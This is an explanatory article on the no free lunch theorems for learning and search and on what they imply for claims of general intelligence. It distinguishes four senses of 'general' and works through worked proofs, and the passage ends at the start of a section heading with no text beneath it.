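# No free lunch theorems and whether general intelligence can exist independently of tasks

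## What does it mean for an intelligence to be general?

Several artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have argued that general intelligence is impossible because of the no free lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results from the 1990s. Roughly, these state that no method of learning or search beats any other when performance is averaged over every logically possible problem. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved the version for search, showing that a method's better performance on one class of problems is offset by worse performance on others. François Chollet, the engineer behind the software library Keras, wrote in 2017 that because of the theorem "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", a passage that MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes and disputes. More recently, *AI Must Embrace Specialization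 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argued that any definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that claims true generality conflicts with the theorem. One of its co-authors, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had already called human generality an illusion and cited "lots of mathematical arguments" for this, according to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025).

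Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reject the inference without denying the mathematics. Much of the disagreement is over what "general" means, and distinguishing its meanings requires a few terms from learning theory.

### Learners, tasks and averages

A *learner* is any rule that takes data and returns predictions or actions. Programs, animals, and people can all be learners. A *task* is a problem with a measure of success, such as labeling cases correctly, finding the highest point of a landscape, or acting well in some environment. A learner need not be sensible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that the definition includes a rule that expects past patterns to continue, a rule that expects them to reverse,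 and a rule that gives the same answer whatever the data.

Here is a small task. A learner sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to name the next one. Most people say 8, because they have spotted the rule "double the position", or 2*n* for the *n*th number. But the data allow other rules, for instance

2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3).

At each of the first three positions, one of the brackets is zero, so this formula also gives 2, 4, 6. At the fourth position it gives 8 + 6 = 14. Doubling the added product would change the fourth number to 20, and multiplying it by −½ would change it to 5. With the right multiplier, the fourth number can be any number.

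Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use the same trick and then ask what makes the plain rule the better guess. Nothing in the data does. Whether a learner that favours plain rules beats one that favours rules of the odd sort depends on which rule is true. Whatever makes a learner prefer one prediction over another when the data allow both is its *inductive bias*. A learner needs such a bias, because without one it would have no reason to answer 8 rather than 14 or 5. Calling this bias a preference for simplicity leaves open what counts as simple. A learner that prefers formulas with low powers of *n* does well on 2, 4, 6 but very badly on the function that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten, which most people would also call simple.

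Whether a bias helps depends on which tasks come up. A *task distribution* gives each task a weight that determines how much it counts. In a book of school puzzles, nearly all the weight after 2, 4, 6 falls on 8. A *uniform average* gives every logically possible task the same weight. If the next number must be a digit from 0 to 9, the uniform average counts each of the ten possible continuations of 2, 4, 6 equally. A learner that answers 8 is then right in one case out of ten, and so is a learner that answers 3. A learner that picks a digit at random has the same success rate on average. If the task is to predict two digits, there are a hundred possible continuations, and every learner still gets an average of a tenth of its predictions right across them, even if it sees the first new digit before guessing the second.

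Equal weights are a strong assumption, though they may sound like a neutral way to express ignorance. MIRI's reply illustrates this with a coin. If every possible sequence of heads and tails has the same weight, a thousand heads in a row are no reason to expect another, because a thousand heads followed by tails is exactly as likely as a thousand heads followed by heads. Suppose instead that the weight is spread evenly over the possible *frequencies* with which the coin lands heads, and that the flips are independent once the frequency is fixed. The probability of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails is then (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. It gives 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and 1001/1002 after a thousand heads and no tails. Both assignments spread weight evenly over something, but only the second lets a learner learn from the coin, and it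 does so quickly.

### Two older problems

The step from 2, 4, 6 to 8 raises the problem of induction, which David Hume described in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again in 1748. Bread has nourished people so far, but it is hard to say what reason this gives us to think the next loaf will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents Hume's argument as a dilemma. The inference assumes that nature will go on as it has, and there are only two ways to argue for that assumption. Logic alone cannot establish it, because the next loaf could be poisonous without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because expecting the assumption to hold in the future because it held in the past already relies on it. Hume accepted that people draw such inferences and get on well by doing so, but he attributed the practice to custom rather than reason.

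Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the no free lunch theorems as a mathematical version of the first half of this dilemma. Every learner does badly in some logically possible situations, so logic alone cannot prove that it will do well. They add that this half does not amount to scepticism, because Hume also needed the charge of circularity to conclude that induction has no rational ground. That charge is a philosophical argument that the theorems do not contain.

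Nelson Goodman added a second difficulty in 1955. Even if the future will resemble the past, we still need to know in which respect. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations imply different colours for emeralds first examined after *t*. "Grue" may seem artificial because its definition includes a date, but Goodman replied that this depends on which words are treated as basic. If "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) are basic, then "green" needs a date in its definition. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, answers that this symmetry is the only new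 thing in the riddle and that it holds only in contrived settings, because ordinary settings contain further facts that distinguish green from grue, and an account of induction may use them.

Norton's answer, if it works, removes the symmetry. It doesn't remove the older observation, shared by the theorems, that a pattern can continue in more than one way. For example, *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every integer *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it is 1681, which is 41 × 41. The theorems treat all continuations alike, so a learner that has seen only green emeralds and predicts blue ones counts as a learner just as much as one that predicts green.

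### Four senses of "general"

To call an intelligence general can be to make any of four claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

In sense 1, a learner is general if it does better than chance on average over all logically possible tasks, with equal weight on each. The theorems show, under conditions stated in the next section, that no learner is general in this sense, because its successes and failures cancel, as they did for the ten digits above. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that when each prediction is a choice between two answers, every learner has an expected error of exactly one half. It is hard to find anyone who claims this kind of generality for a person or a machine. AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems* concedes that no system could perform well in every possible universe, but replies that an AGI would have to perform well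 in only one.

Sense 2 drops the average and compares the learner with its rivals on each task separately. A learner is general in this sense if, on every task whose data some computer program could generate, it does nearly as well as any rival program. Learning theorists use the term *regret* for how much more a learner loses than a rival does on the same data. Sense 2 requires low regret on every task, which is weaker than requiring success on every task. A learner that fails to predict a fair coin can still be general, because every rival fails too. A learner is not general in this sense if its regret against some program keeps growing on even one computable task.

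The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a way to build such tasks in 1963. His method runs the learner and makes each item in the sequence the opposite of the learner's prediction. If the learner is a program, so is this method, and a rival that follows it predicts every item correctly while the learner gets every one wrong. So no program is general in sense 2. Solomonoff induction, the best-known candidate, escapes this argument only because no computer can run it exactly. It predicts with a weighted mixture of all programs, giving shorter ones more weight. Ebtekar and colleagues describe it as competitive with all computable learners, up to a constant that can be large when the rival is a specialist with background knowledge.

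Sense 3 is in-principle universality, the ability to compute or learn any computable function given unlimited time, memory and data. Hassabis appealed to it in his public reply to LeCun. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but still called brains and current AI models approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and some can run any program. Refuting a claim of universality would require finding a computable function that the system could not compute or learn however much time, memory and data it had.

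Sense 3 is easier to meet if it requires a system to "compute" functions than if it requires the system to "learn" them. A system that can follow any instructions can compute any computable function, provided that someone supplies the instructions. But if the system is itself a program, it cannot learn every such function from examples alone. Putnam's recipe applies again, and there is some computable sequence that the program will keep failing to predict, however much time and data it has. Even on the easier reading, sense 3 sets no limit on the time or resources a system may need. A system could meet it and still need longer than the age of the universe to learn to tie a knot. Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar objection. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines and add that, even if they are, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction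 of the possible problems.

Sense 4 is broad competence, meaning good performance or fast learning over a wide but stated range of real-world tasks. It comes in degrees, which MIRI's reply illustrates with predictors of coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time and poor for most others. Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred flips to do about as well on that coin, but it can also learn to predict a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. It cannot learn the repeating pattern heads, tails, tails, and settles on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person soon recognises the pattern and predicts each flip with near certainty. Each predictor copes with a wider variety of likely real-world environments than the one before it, but none is general in sense 1.

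The reply makes the same point about people on the Moon. Human evolution did not prepare anyone to live there, but the Moon is similar enough to the Earth at a deep level that people can still learn from experience. A human would be lost in a universe where each measurement of an electron's charge had no connection with the last. Broad competence therefore always depends on some structure in the world, as its defenders openly say.

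A claim of broad competence fails if the learner does badly, or learns slowly, on tasks in the range the claim names. That makes it the easiest of the four to test, but only once someone has named the range and said which kind of success counts. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by these two choices. A definition may require a system that can already do the tasks or one that can learn them, and the tasks may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or the important things humans can do. They also argue that calling a system "general" is a contradiction if the definition covers only a subset of tasks. Yudkowsky, by contrast, calls one predictor more general than another if it handles a broader class of problems in the actual world.

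## What do the no free lunch theorems for learning prove?

The proof that no learner beats chance under a uniform average works by counting, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald begin with an example small enough to count by hand.

### Three bowls of oatmeal

Suppose someone eats oatmeal every morning and predicts, before tasting it, whether the bowl will be tasty (T) or not (N), based only on how the earlier bowls turned out. Over three days there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A prediction rule needs a guess for seven situations: the first morning, the second morning after T or after N, and the third morning after TT, TN, NT or NN. Each guess can be T or N, so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules.

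The table below shows how many wrong guesses three of them make. "Same again" and "Opposite" both start with T. After that, "Same again" predicts whatever happened the day before, and "Opposite" predicts the reverse. "Always T" predicts T every day, regardless of the evidence.

| History | Same again | Opposite | Always T |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 | 1 |
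| TNN | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Each column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, and the other 125 rules have the same tally. This is because, for any rule, exactly one history produces each string of results, such as right, wrong, right. Here the rule's first guess was right, so we know the first bowl. The first bowl determines the second guess, which was wrong, so we know the second bowl. We can work out the third bowl in the same way. There are eight such strings, and one has no wrong guesses, three have one, three have two, and one has three.

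If a rule's error is the share of its predictions that are wrong, then of the eight histories, every rule has error 0 in one, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one. The average is (0 + 1 + 2 + 1)/8 = 1/2. The average is also 1/2 if a forecaster instead gives a probability *p* that a bowl will be tasty, and the error is *p* if it isn't and 1 − *p* if it is. Cautious forecasts make very high and very low errors rarer, but they don't change the average.

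### Cases the learner has not seen

The original theorems concern classification, where the learner sees some labelled cases and has to label others. Suppose that before tasting a bowl of oatmeal, the eater can check whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. That gives eight kinds of bowl. If these features determine whether a bowl is tasty, a task is a labelling of the eight kinds as tasty or not, and there are 2⁸ = 256 tasks.

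Suppose the learner has seen six of the eight kinds and all six were bad. Those observations rule out 252 of the 256 labellings. The four that remain label the two unseen kinds NN, NT, TN and TT. Whatever the learner predicts for these two kinds, it gets both right in one labelling, one right in two, and neither right in one, so its average error on them is 1/2. The six observations therefore don't favour any answer about the unseen kinds.

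### The theorem and its proof

*Off-training-set error* is the error rate on cases that did not appear in the training data. The general result about it comes from Schaffer, in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994), and from David Wolpert, most famously in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). In its simplest form, the result applies to any finite set of cases and any training data that leave some of them out. Under a uniform average over all labellings, every learner has the same expected off-training-set error, which is 1/2 with two labels and 1 − 1/*k* with *k* labels.

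Ebtekar and colleagues prove the main step by counting. Suppose there are *N* cases and *k* possible labels, and the training data cover *n* of the cases.

1. Hold the training data fixed. Each of the *N* − *n* unseen cases can still have any of *k* labels, so *k*^(*N*−*n*) labellings agree with the data.
2. Pick one unseen case. For each label, exactly *k*^(*N*−*n*−1) of those labellings give the case that label. Every label therefore has an equal share, 1/*k*.
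3. The learner has the same data whichever of these labellings is true, so it makes the same prediction in all of them. That prediction is right in a share 1/*k* and wrong in the rest.
4. The same holds for every other unseen case, so the average error over the unseen cases is 1 − 1/*k*.
5. Nothing in steps 1 to 4 depended on which labels the training cases had. Every labelling belongs to exactly one group that shares the same training labels, and the average is 1 − 1/*k* in each group, so it is 1 − 1/*k* overall.

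Ebtekar and colleagues use the example of functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return a whole number in the same range. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions fit the data. About 15 quintillion of them send 0 to 0, and exactly as many send it to each of the other numbers in the range.

Wolpert and Schaffer's own version also allows for chance. Each kind of bowl has some probability *p* of being tasty, and the uniform average weights all values of *p* between 0 and 1 equally, independently for each kind. A learner that predicts "tasty" for an unseen kind is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and one that predicts "not tasty" is wrong with probability *p*. Averaged over *p*, both probabilities are 1/2. The argument works no matter how common each kind of bowl is.

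Schaffer described the result as a conservation law, in which better-than-chance performance in some situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. Wolpert compared learners in pairs. Loosely speaking, for any two learners, each has the lower error on the same number of tasks. This is because, with the training data fixed, each labelling of the unseen bowls on which one learner wins can be paired with a labelling on which the other wins by the same margin. The second labelling is the same as the first, except that wherever the learners disagree about a bowl, the label that one predicts is swapped for the label that the other predicts.

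Fitting the training data well doesn't change the count either. Wolpert had already proved in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify a link between a method's error on its training set and its error on other data. A learner that got all six known bowls wrong would still have an average error of 1/2 on the other two.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the same proof covers learners that use experience with earlier tasks to judge which kinds of labelling to expect, because learning from earlier tasks is itself a learning task. Each whole task becomes one "case", and its complete labelling becomes that case's "label". After any number of past tasks, every possible next task occurs in equally many of the task sequences that remain possible.

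They apply this to a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born with one fixed function from the numbers 0–18 to the numbers 0–18. Each day a new number comes up, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number when given it. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11 have come up, every survivor gets those three right. But if the original population contained every function in equal proportions, only one survivor in nineteen gets through the fourth day, the same rate as on the first. Selection can improve the odds on new numbers only if some functions were more common than others at the start.

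All of this assumes equal weights. In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) accept the conservation law but argue that adding up performance this way is relevant only in a uniformly random universe.

### Why the theorem leaves out cases the learner has seen

If the error rate included the training cases, some learners would be better than others. Take two learners that have seen six of the eight kinds of bowl. One remembers the six labels and answers N for the other two kinds. Its average error over all eight kinds is 2/8 × 1/2 = 1/8. The other reverses the six labels and also answers N for the rest, so its average error is 6/8 + 1/8 = 7/8. Remembering helps in every possible world where the labels stay fixed, so the theorem can hold only if the error rate excludes the training cases.

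Most of learning theory measures error on a fresh draw from the same source as the training data, and that draw can repeat a training case. Wolpert considered off-training-set error, which excludes such repeats, the more natural measure of generalisation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are less sure, because when labels depend partly on chance, a learner that has seen one hot, bright, reeking bowl still has to estimate how often such bowls are tasty.

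The unusual error measure is a reason to dismiss the theorem when the set of possible cases is small, but not when it is large. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a bound for cases described by *m* yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally likely. After *n* examples, error measured with and without the cases already seen differs on average by at most *n*/2^*m*. With 40 features and a million examples, that is less than one in a million, because almost every freshly drawn case is new. The two measures are often close for uneven distributions as well, though not always.

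This closeness makes it harder to see how the theorem is consistent with the positive results of learning theory. Suppose a learner has a fixed list of 1,000 classification rules and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on 10,000 examples. By a standard result, its expected error on fresh draws is within √(ln 1000 / 20,000), or about 0.019, of the error of the best rule on the list, whatever the task. Yet under the uniform average the same learner has an off-training-set error of 1/2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that both can be true because the positive result compares the learner only with rules on its own list. If nearly every fresh case is new and all labellings count equally, the best rule on the list can also be expected to have an error close to 1/2, so the learner can nearly match it and still do no better than guessing.

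Wolpert also pointed out that learning theory does not show that a learner's off-training-set error is probably low, even if the learner chooses from a limited set of rules and makes few mistakes on a large training set. This is consistent with the result about the 1,000 rules. If coin flips decide the labels, the chance that any of the 1,000 rules fits 100 different cases perfectly is less than one in 10²⁷, which is too small to upset a result about what happens on average over training sets. But in the few labellings where such a fit does happen, the labels of the unseen cases are still evenly split.

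### The choice of error measure

The theorem also depends on how wrong answers are scored. The proof uses zero-one loss, which counts a right answer as 0 and any wrong answer as 1. Step 3 works because every guess has the same total loss when we add it up over all possible labels.

With squared error, the totals differ. Suppose the label is a digit from 0 to 9, each value is equally likely, and the loss is the square of the distance between the guess and the truth. The average loss is 28.5 for always guessing 0, 10.5 for always guessing 3, and 8.25, the lowest possible, for always guessing 4.5. In a working paper for the Santa Fe Institute, Wolpert noted that losses such as squared error do allow a priori distinctions between learners.

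These distinctions do not support learning from data, though. The best strategy in the example is to answer 4.5 regardless of the data. Under the uniform average, an unseen label is independent of the training data, so a learner's average loss depends only on how often it makes each guess. Wolpert makes the same point by comparing a learner with a "randomized" version of itself, which has the same average loss even under squared error.

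### A worst case for every learner

A different theorem has the same name. It appears in a widely used textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), *Understanding Machine Learning*, and it doesn't average over tasks at all. Take any learner for problems with two labels, and let it have *m* training examples, where *m* is less than half the number of possible cases. Then there is a task with these two properties:

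- Some classification rule makes no errors on it.
- With probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the training examples, the learner ends up with an error of at least 1/8.

The error here is the ordinary kind, measured on fresh draws that may repeat training cases. Another learner can solve the task perfectly, for example one that outputs the correct rule whatever the data.

The proof applies the count from the oatmeal examples to 2*m* of the possible cases, all made equally likely. A training set of *m* examples leaves at least half of them unseen. Averaged over all labellings, the learner's error on the unseen cases is 1/2, so its average error on all 2*m* cases is at least 1/4. Some labelling must therefore have an expected error of at least 1/4, and that labelling is the hard task.

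The last step is to turn the bound on expected error into a bound on probability. Let *q* be the probability that the learner's error on the hard task is 1/8 or more. Its error is at most 1 with probability *q* and less than 1/8 otherwise, so its expected error is at most *q* + (1 − *q*)/8. Since the expected error is at least 1/4, *q* must be at least 1/7.

This proof uses the uniform average only to find the hard task. The theorem does not establish how common such tasks are, so an objection to equal weights does not affect it. Hirata (2025) formalised the theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of computer-checked proofs.

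The condition on the number of examples is easy to meet. With 40 yes-or-no features, there are about 1.1 trillion possible cases, so the theorem applies to every learner with fewer than about 550 billion examples.

But the theorem proves less than Wolpert and Schaffer's in another respect. Its hard task is tailored to one learner, so it doesn't show whether two learners are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss results by the philosopher Gordon Belot (2021) in which some learners are clearly better than others. In the problems he studies, a learner predicts an endless sequence of zeros and ones. For each computable learner, there is another that succeeds on every sequence where the first succeeds and on some others too, so no computable learner is best.

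### Data that are far from uniform

The hard task in the textbook proof has 2*m* equally likely cases, but cases in real data are rarely equally likely. For example, a few words make up much of any text. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, examine how much of the theorem still holds when some cases are much more common than others.

They measure unevenness with *Rényi entropy*. If the cases have probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the entropy of order *α*, for *α* between 0 and 1, is

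*H*_α = ln(*q*₁^α + *q*₂^α + …) / (1 − *α*).

At *α* = 1, *H*_α is defined by its limit, the ordinary Shannon entropy. The exponential of *H*_α is an effective number of cases. If a thousand cases are equally likely, it is 1,000 for every *α*. If instead one case has probability 0.99 and another thousand share the remaining 0.01 equally, the effective number is 1,001 at *α* = 0 (which counts every possible case), about 17 at *α* = 1/2, and about 1.1 at *α* = 1.

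Suzuki and Wang prove an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit is on the gap between a learner's error on its training data and its error on newly drawn examples. The number of training examples that is enough to keep this gap small is roughly proportional to the effective number of cases, and it rises steeply as the permitted gap shrinks. It doesn't depend on the size or complexity of the learner's model. Replacing meaningful labels with random ones from a set of ten multiplies the effective number of cases by ten, which agrees with the observation that neural networks can fit random labels on their training images but then do badly on new images.

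The lower limit is a new no free lunch theorem. For any cap on the effective number of cases, and any learner with at most half that many examples, there is a task within the cap on which the learner fails by the same margins as in the textbook theorem. So a domain of a trillion cases need not require half a trillion examples. If we know the data are concentrated enough that the effective number of cases is 10,000, the theorem guarantees failure only for learners with 5,000 examples or fewer.

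The proof of the lower limit applies the older theorem to a subset of equally likely cases whose size equals the cap. It therefore shows that knowing the cap is not enough to guarantee success with fewer examples. It doesn't show that every uneven distribution with the same entropy is that hard.

The upper limit covers only learners that involve no randomness and ignore the order of the examples, which excludes the stochastic training methods behind most current neural networks. A rule can also have a small gap and a high error. For example, a rule that always answers N has a small gap but may be wrong half the time. Suzuki and Wang concede that their theory cannot in practice explain why existing large models succeed, because a reliable estimate of the entropy would require more data than there are possible cases.

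### Methods that succeed in the limit

These limits may seem to conflict with a theorem about nearest-neighbour methods that the statistician Charles Stone proved in 1977. These methods label a new case by majority vote among the *k* most similar training cases. Stone showed that they are *universally consistent* if, as the number of examples increases, *k* grows without limit but shrinks towards zero as a fraction of that number. Universal consistency means that, whatever the distribution of cases and labels, the method's expected error on fresh draws approaches the lowest error that any classification rule could achieve. The theorem covers cases described by a fixed number of numerical features, and it requires the examples to be independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

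With finitely many cases, a learner can be consistent and still get no free lunch. Suppose the eight kinds of bowl are equally common and a learner memorises the labels it sees, answering N for any new kind. The chance that a fresh bowl is of an unseen kind is (7/8)^*n* after *n* bowls, which is about 45 per cent after six bowls, 7 per cent after twenty and 0.1 per cent after fifty. Averaged over all 256 labellings, the learner's error on fresh bowls is half that chance, so it falls towards zero as fewer kinds remain unseen. Its average off-training-set error stays at 1/2 for as long as any kind remains unseen.

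When the features are continuous, the learner may never see exactly the same case twice, so the method relies on similar cases instead. For example, a line might be divided into 1,000 equal stripes that alternate between tasty and not tasty. With 100 examples scattered along the line, the nearest example to a new point is typically several stripes away, and a prediction based on it is little better than a coin flip. With 100,000 examples, there are about a hundred in each stripe, and nearly all predictions are right. If the line had a million stripes, 100,000 examples would be too few, though more data would eventually be enough. For any number of examples, there is some task divided too finely for the learner to predict well.

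The textbook theorem implies that no single schedule can bound how quickly the nearest-neighbour method's expected error approaches the best possible on every task. Such a schedule would limit the gap between the two after each number of examples, and if the limit approached zero, it would drop below 1/4 at some number *n*. But there is a task with 2*n* cases on which the best possible error is zero and the method's expected error after *n* examples is at least 1/4. Universal consistency therefore means that some number of examples is enough for each task, but not that any one number is enough for all tasks.

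Stone's theorem also does not conflict with Putnam's proof, because it assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the sequence in Putnam's proof is instead built to contradict the learner.

### What has been proved

- **Equal averages (Wolpert, Schaffer).** Every learner has the same average error on unseen cases, which is 1/2 when there are two labels. This assumes that all labellings have equal weight and that every wrong answer counts the same.
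- **Equal averages across tasks (Ebtekar and colleagues).** Past tasks are no guide to the next one. This assumes that all sequences of tasks have equal weight.
- **Squared error (Wolpert).** Some learners have a lower average loss than others under equal weights, but none of them gains anything by using the data.
- **The worst case (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David).** With two labels and fewer examples than half the number of cases, every learner has some task on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although another learner solves that task perfectly. This needs no assumption about how much each task counts.
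- **The worst case with capped entropy (Suzuki and Wang).** The same failure can occur whenever the number of examples is at most half the cap on the effective number of cases.
- **Universal consistency (Stone).** Suitable nearest-neighbour methods approach the best possible error on every task with numerical features, provided the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. There is no rate that holds for all such tasks.

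## What do the theorems for search prove, and when do they fail to apply?

A search method chooses which case to look at next and succeeds by finding a good one, whereas a learner predicts the values of cases it has not seen. A chemist who tests compounds one after another for the strongest effect is searching, and so is a program that tries out delivery routes. The theorem Wolpert and Macready proved in 1997 covers searches over a finite set of points with a finite set of possible values. Each task is a function that assigns a value to every point. The method gets information about the function only by evaluating points one at a time. It can use all earlier results to choose the next point, but it never evaluates a point twice.

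Let *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) be the probability that method *a*, after *m* evaluations of the function *f*, has seen exactly the sequence of values *d*. Then for any two methods *a* and *b*,

Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over every function from the points to the values. Any score that depends only on the values seen, such as the highest so far, therefore has the same average for both methods.

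### Three points and eight functions

If three points in a row each have the value 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions, from 000 to 111. A method looking for a 1 tries the points one at a time. Whichever point it tries first has a 1 in four of the functions. In the other four, whichever point it tries second has a 1 in two. The last point has a 1 in one of the remaining two functions, and 000 has no 1. These counts are the same for every method, whatever order it tries the points in.

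As with the bowls of oatmeal, each method gets each of the eight possible sequences of results from exactly one function. Wolpert and Macready extend the result to methods that choose points partly at random.

One consequence is that hill climbing, which moves to the best neighbouring point, finds high values no faster on average than hill descending, which moves to the worst. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* also gives the average time a search takes. If *n* of *N* points are good enough, every method needs (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1) evaluations on average to find one. When only one point is good enough, that is two evaluations for three points and about half a million for a million points.

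### Closure under permutation

Now suppose the values never decrease from left to right. Only 000, 001, 011 and 111 remain, and it matters where the search starts.

| First 1 found | All eight functions, any method | Four non-decreasing functions, starting from the right | Four non-decreasing functions, starting from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step one | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Step two | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Step three | 1 | 0 | 1 |
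| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A set of functions is *closed under permutation* if relabeling the points in any way leaves the set unchanged. The smaller set is not closed, because it contains 001 but not 010 or 100, which have the same values at different points. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally weighted functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

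The set {001, 010, 100} is closed, and every method finds the 1 at step one on one function, at step two on another and at step three on the third. In the non-decreasing set, a method that evaluates points from right to left produces the sequence 1, 0, 0 on 001. A method that evaluates them from left to right would produce that sequence only on 100, which is not in the set. A score that awards one point for 1, 0, 0 and nothing for any other sequence therefore gives the first method one point across the set and the second method none. The same construction works for any set that lacks a relabelling of one of its functions.

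### How rare closed sets are

To count the closed sets, we group the functions by how often each value occurs. A closed set contains all of a group or none of it. With three points and two values there are four groups (no 1s, one 1, two 1s and three 1s), which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 closed sets out of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets. For *N* points and *k* values, the number of groups is the binomial coefficient "*N* + *k* − 1 choose *N*". Igel and Toussaint show in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold* (2003) how quickly closed sets become rare as the number of points grows. If the points are the eight three-bit strings and the values are still 0 and 1, fewer than one set in 10⁷⁴ is closed.

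This count gives every *set* of functions the same weight, which is no easier to defend than giving every function the same weight. The few closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice. Igel and Toussaint raise this worry themselves, and their answer relies on the fact that real search spaces usually have neighbouring points.

Suppose the functions are temperature maps, and on every map the difference between neighbouring points is smaller than the widest range of temperatures found on any one map. If the set were closed, it would still contain the map with the widest range after its points were relabelled to make the hottest and coldest neighbours. That relabelled map would break the limit, so the set cannot be closed. A similar argument applies to local minima, which are points lower than all their neighbours. On strings of *n* bits, where neighbours differ in one bit, a function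 can have up to 2^(*n*−1) local minima. If the functions studied in a field never have that many, they do not form a closed set.

Even then, the gain may be small. If a set is not closed, it follows only that some two methods differ on some score, which is why Igel and Toussaint call the gain a possible "free appetizer". *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) proves that sums of terms in two variables each do not form a closed set, but calls the consequence "rather weak".

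When a set of functions is not closed under permutation, two search methods can have different average scores, but the difference may be tiny. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and we delete 001 from the eight functions. The totals of any two methods on the remaining seven can differ by at most 1, so their averages differ by at most 1/7. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 2^1,048,576 functions, and deleting one of them makes any two averages differ by less than 10^-315,000. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, work out more generally how large a difference an unclosed set allows. The difference can also be large, as it was for the non-decreasing functions, where the chance of finding a 1 on the first try was 3/4 from one end and 1/4 from the other.

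### Unequal weights

Search methods can tie even when some problems are more likely than others, so the unequal probabilities of real problems are not enough reason to dismiss the theorem. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, Igel and Toussaint (2004) prove that search methods tie exactly when all functions in the same group have the same probability. The groups themselves can have very different probabilities. For example, if each of the three points independently has a 1 with probability 0.9, then 001, 010 and 100 form a group in which each function has probability 0.009, while 011, 101 and 110 form a group in which each has probability 0.081. All methods still tie under this far from uniform distribution because the probabilities are equal within each group.

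Igel and Toussaint add that a distribution picked at random meets this condition with probability zero. Wolpert and Macready had already argued that such results offer little comfort, because structure doesn't help a searcher who doesn't know what it is. Suppose the values never decrease along *some* ordering of the three points, but every ordering is equally likely. If the four non-decreasing functions are equally likely under each ordering, then 000 and 111 have probability 1/4 each and the other six functions have 1/12 each. Every method then has a 1/2 chance of finding a 1 on its first try, and the methods also tie on later steps. Knowing the structure can help, as it does in the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Wolpert and Macready believe that years of research on it have produced methods matched to the instances researchers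 care about.

Partial knowledge of the function can be enough to make one search method better than another. Suppose we know that the values along the row either never decrease or never increase, but not which, and that the six functions this allows are equally likely. Each point has a 1 in three of the six, so no starting point is better than another. But if we start at the right-hand point and find a 0, the function must be 000, 100 or 110, so the left-hand point is more likely to have a 1 than the middle one. A method that checks the opposite end next finds a 1 within two steps in five of the six cases, compared with four for a method that checks the middle next.

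A search method's good record so far cannot, on logical grounds alone, replace this kind of knowledge. Wolpert and Macready also hold one function fixed and average over all pairs of methods that could have produced the results seen so far. On that average, continuing with the method that has found the better value does no better than switching to the other.

### Prediction can work where search does not

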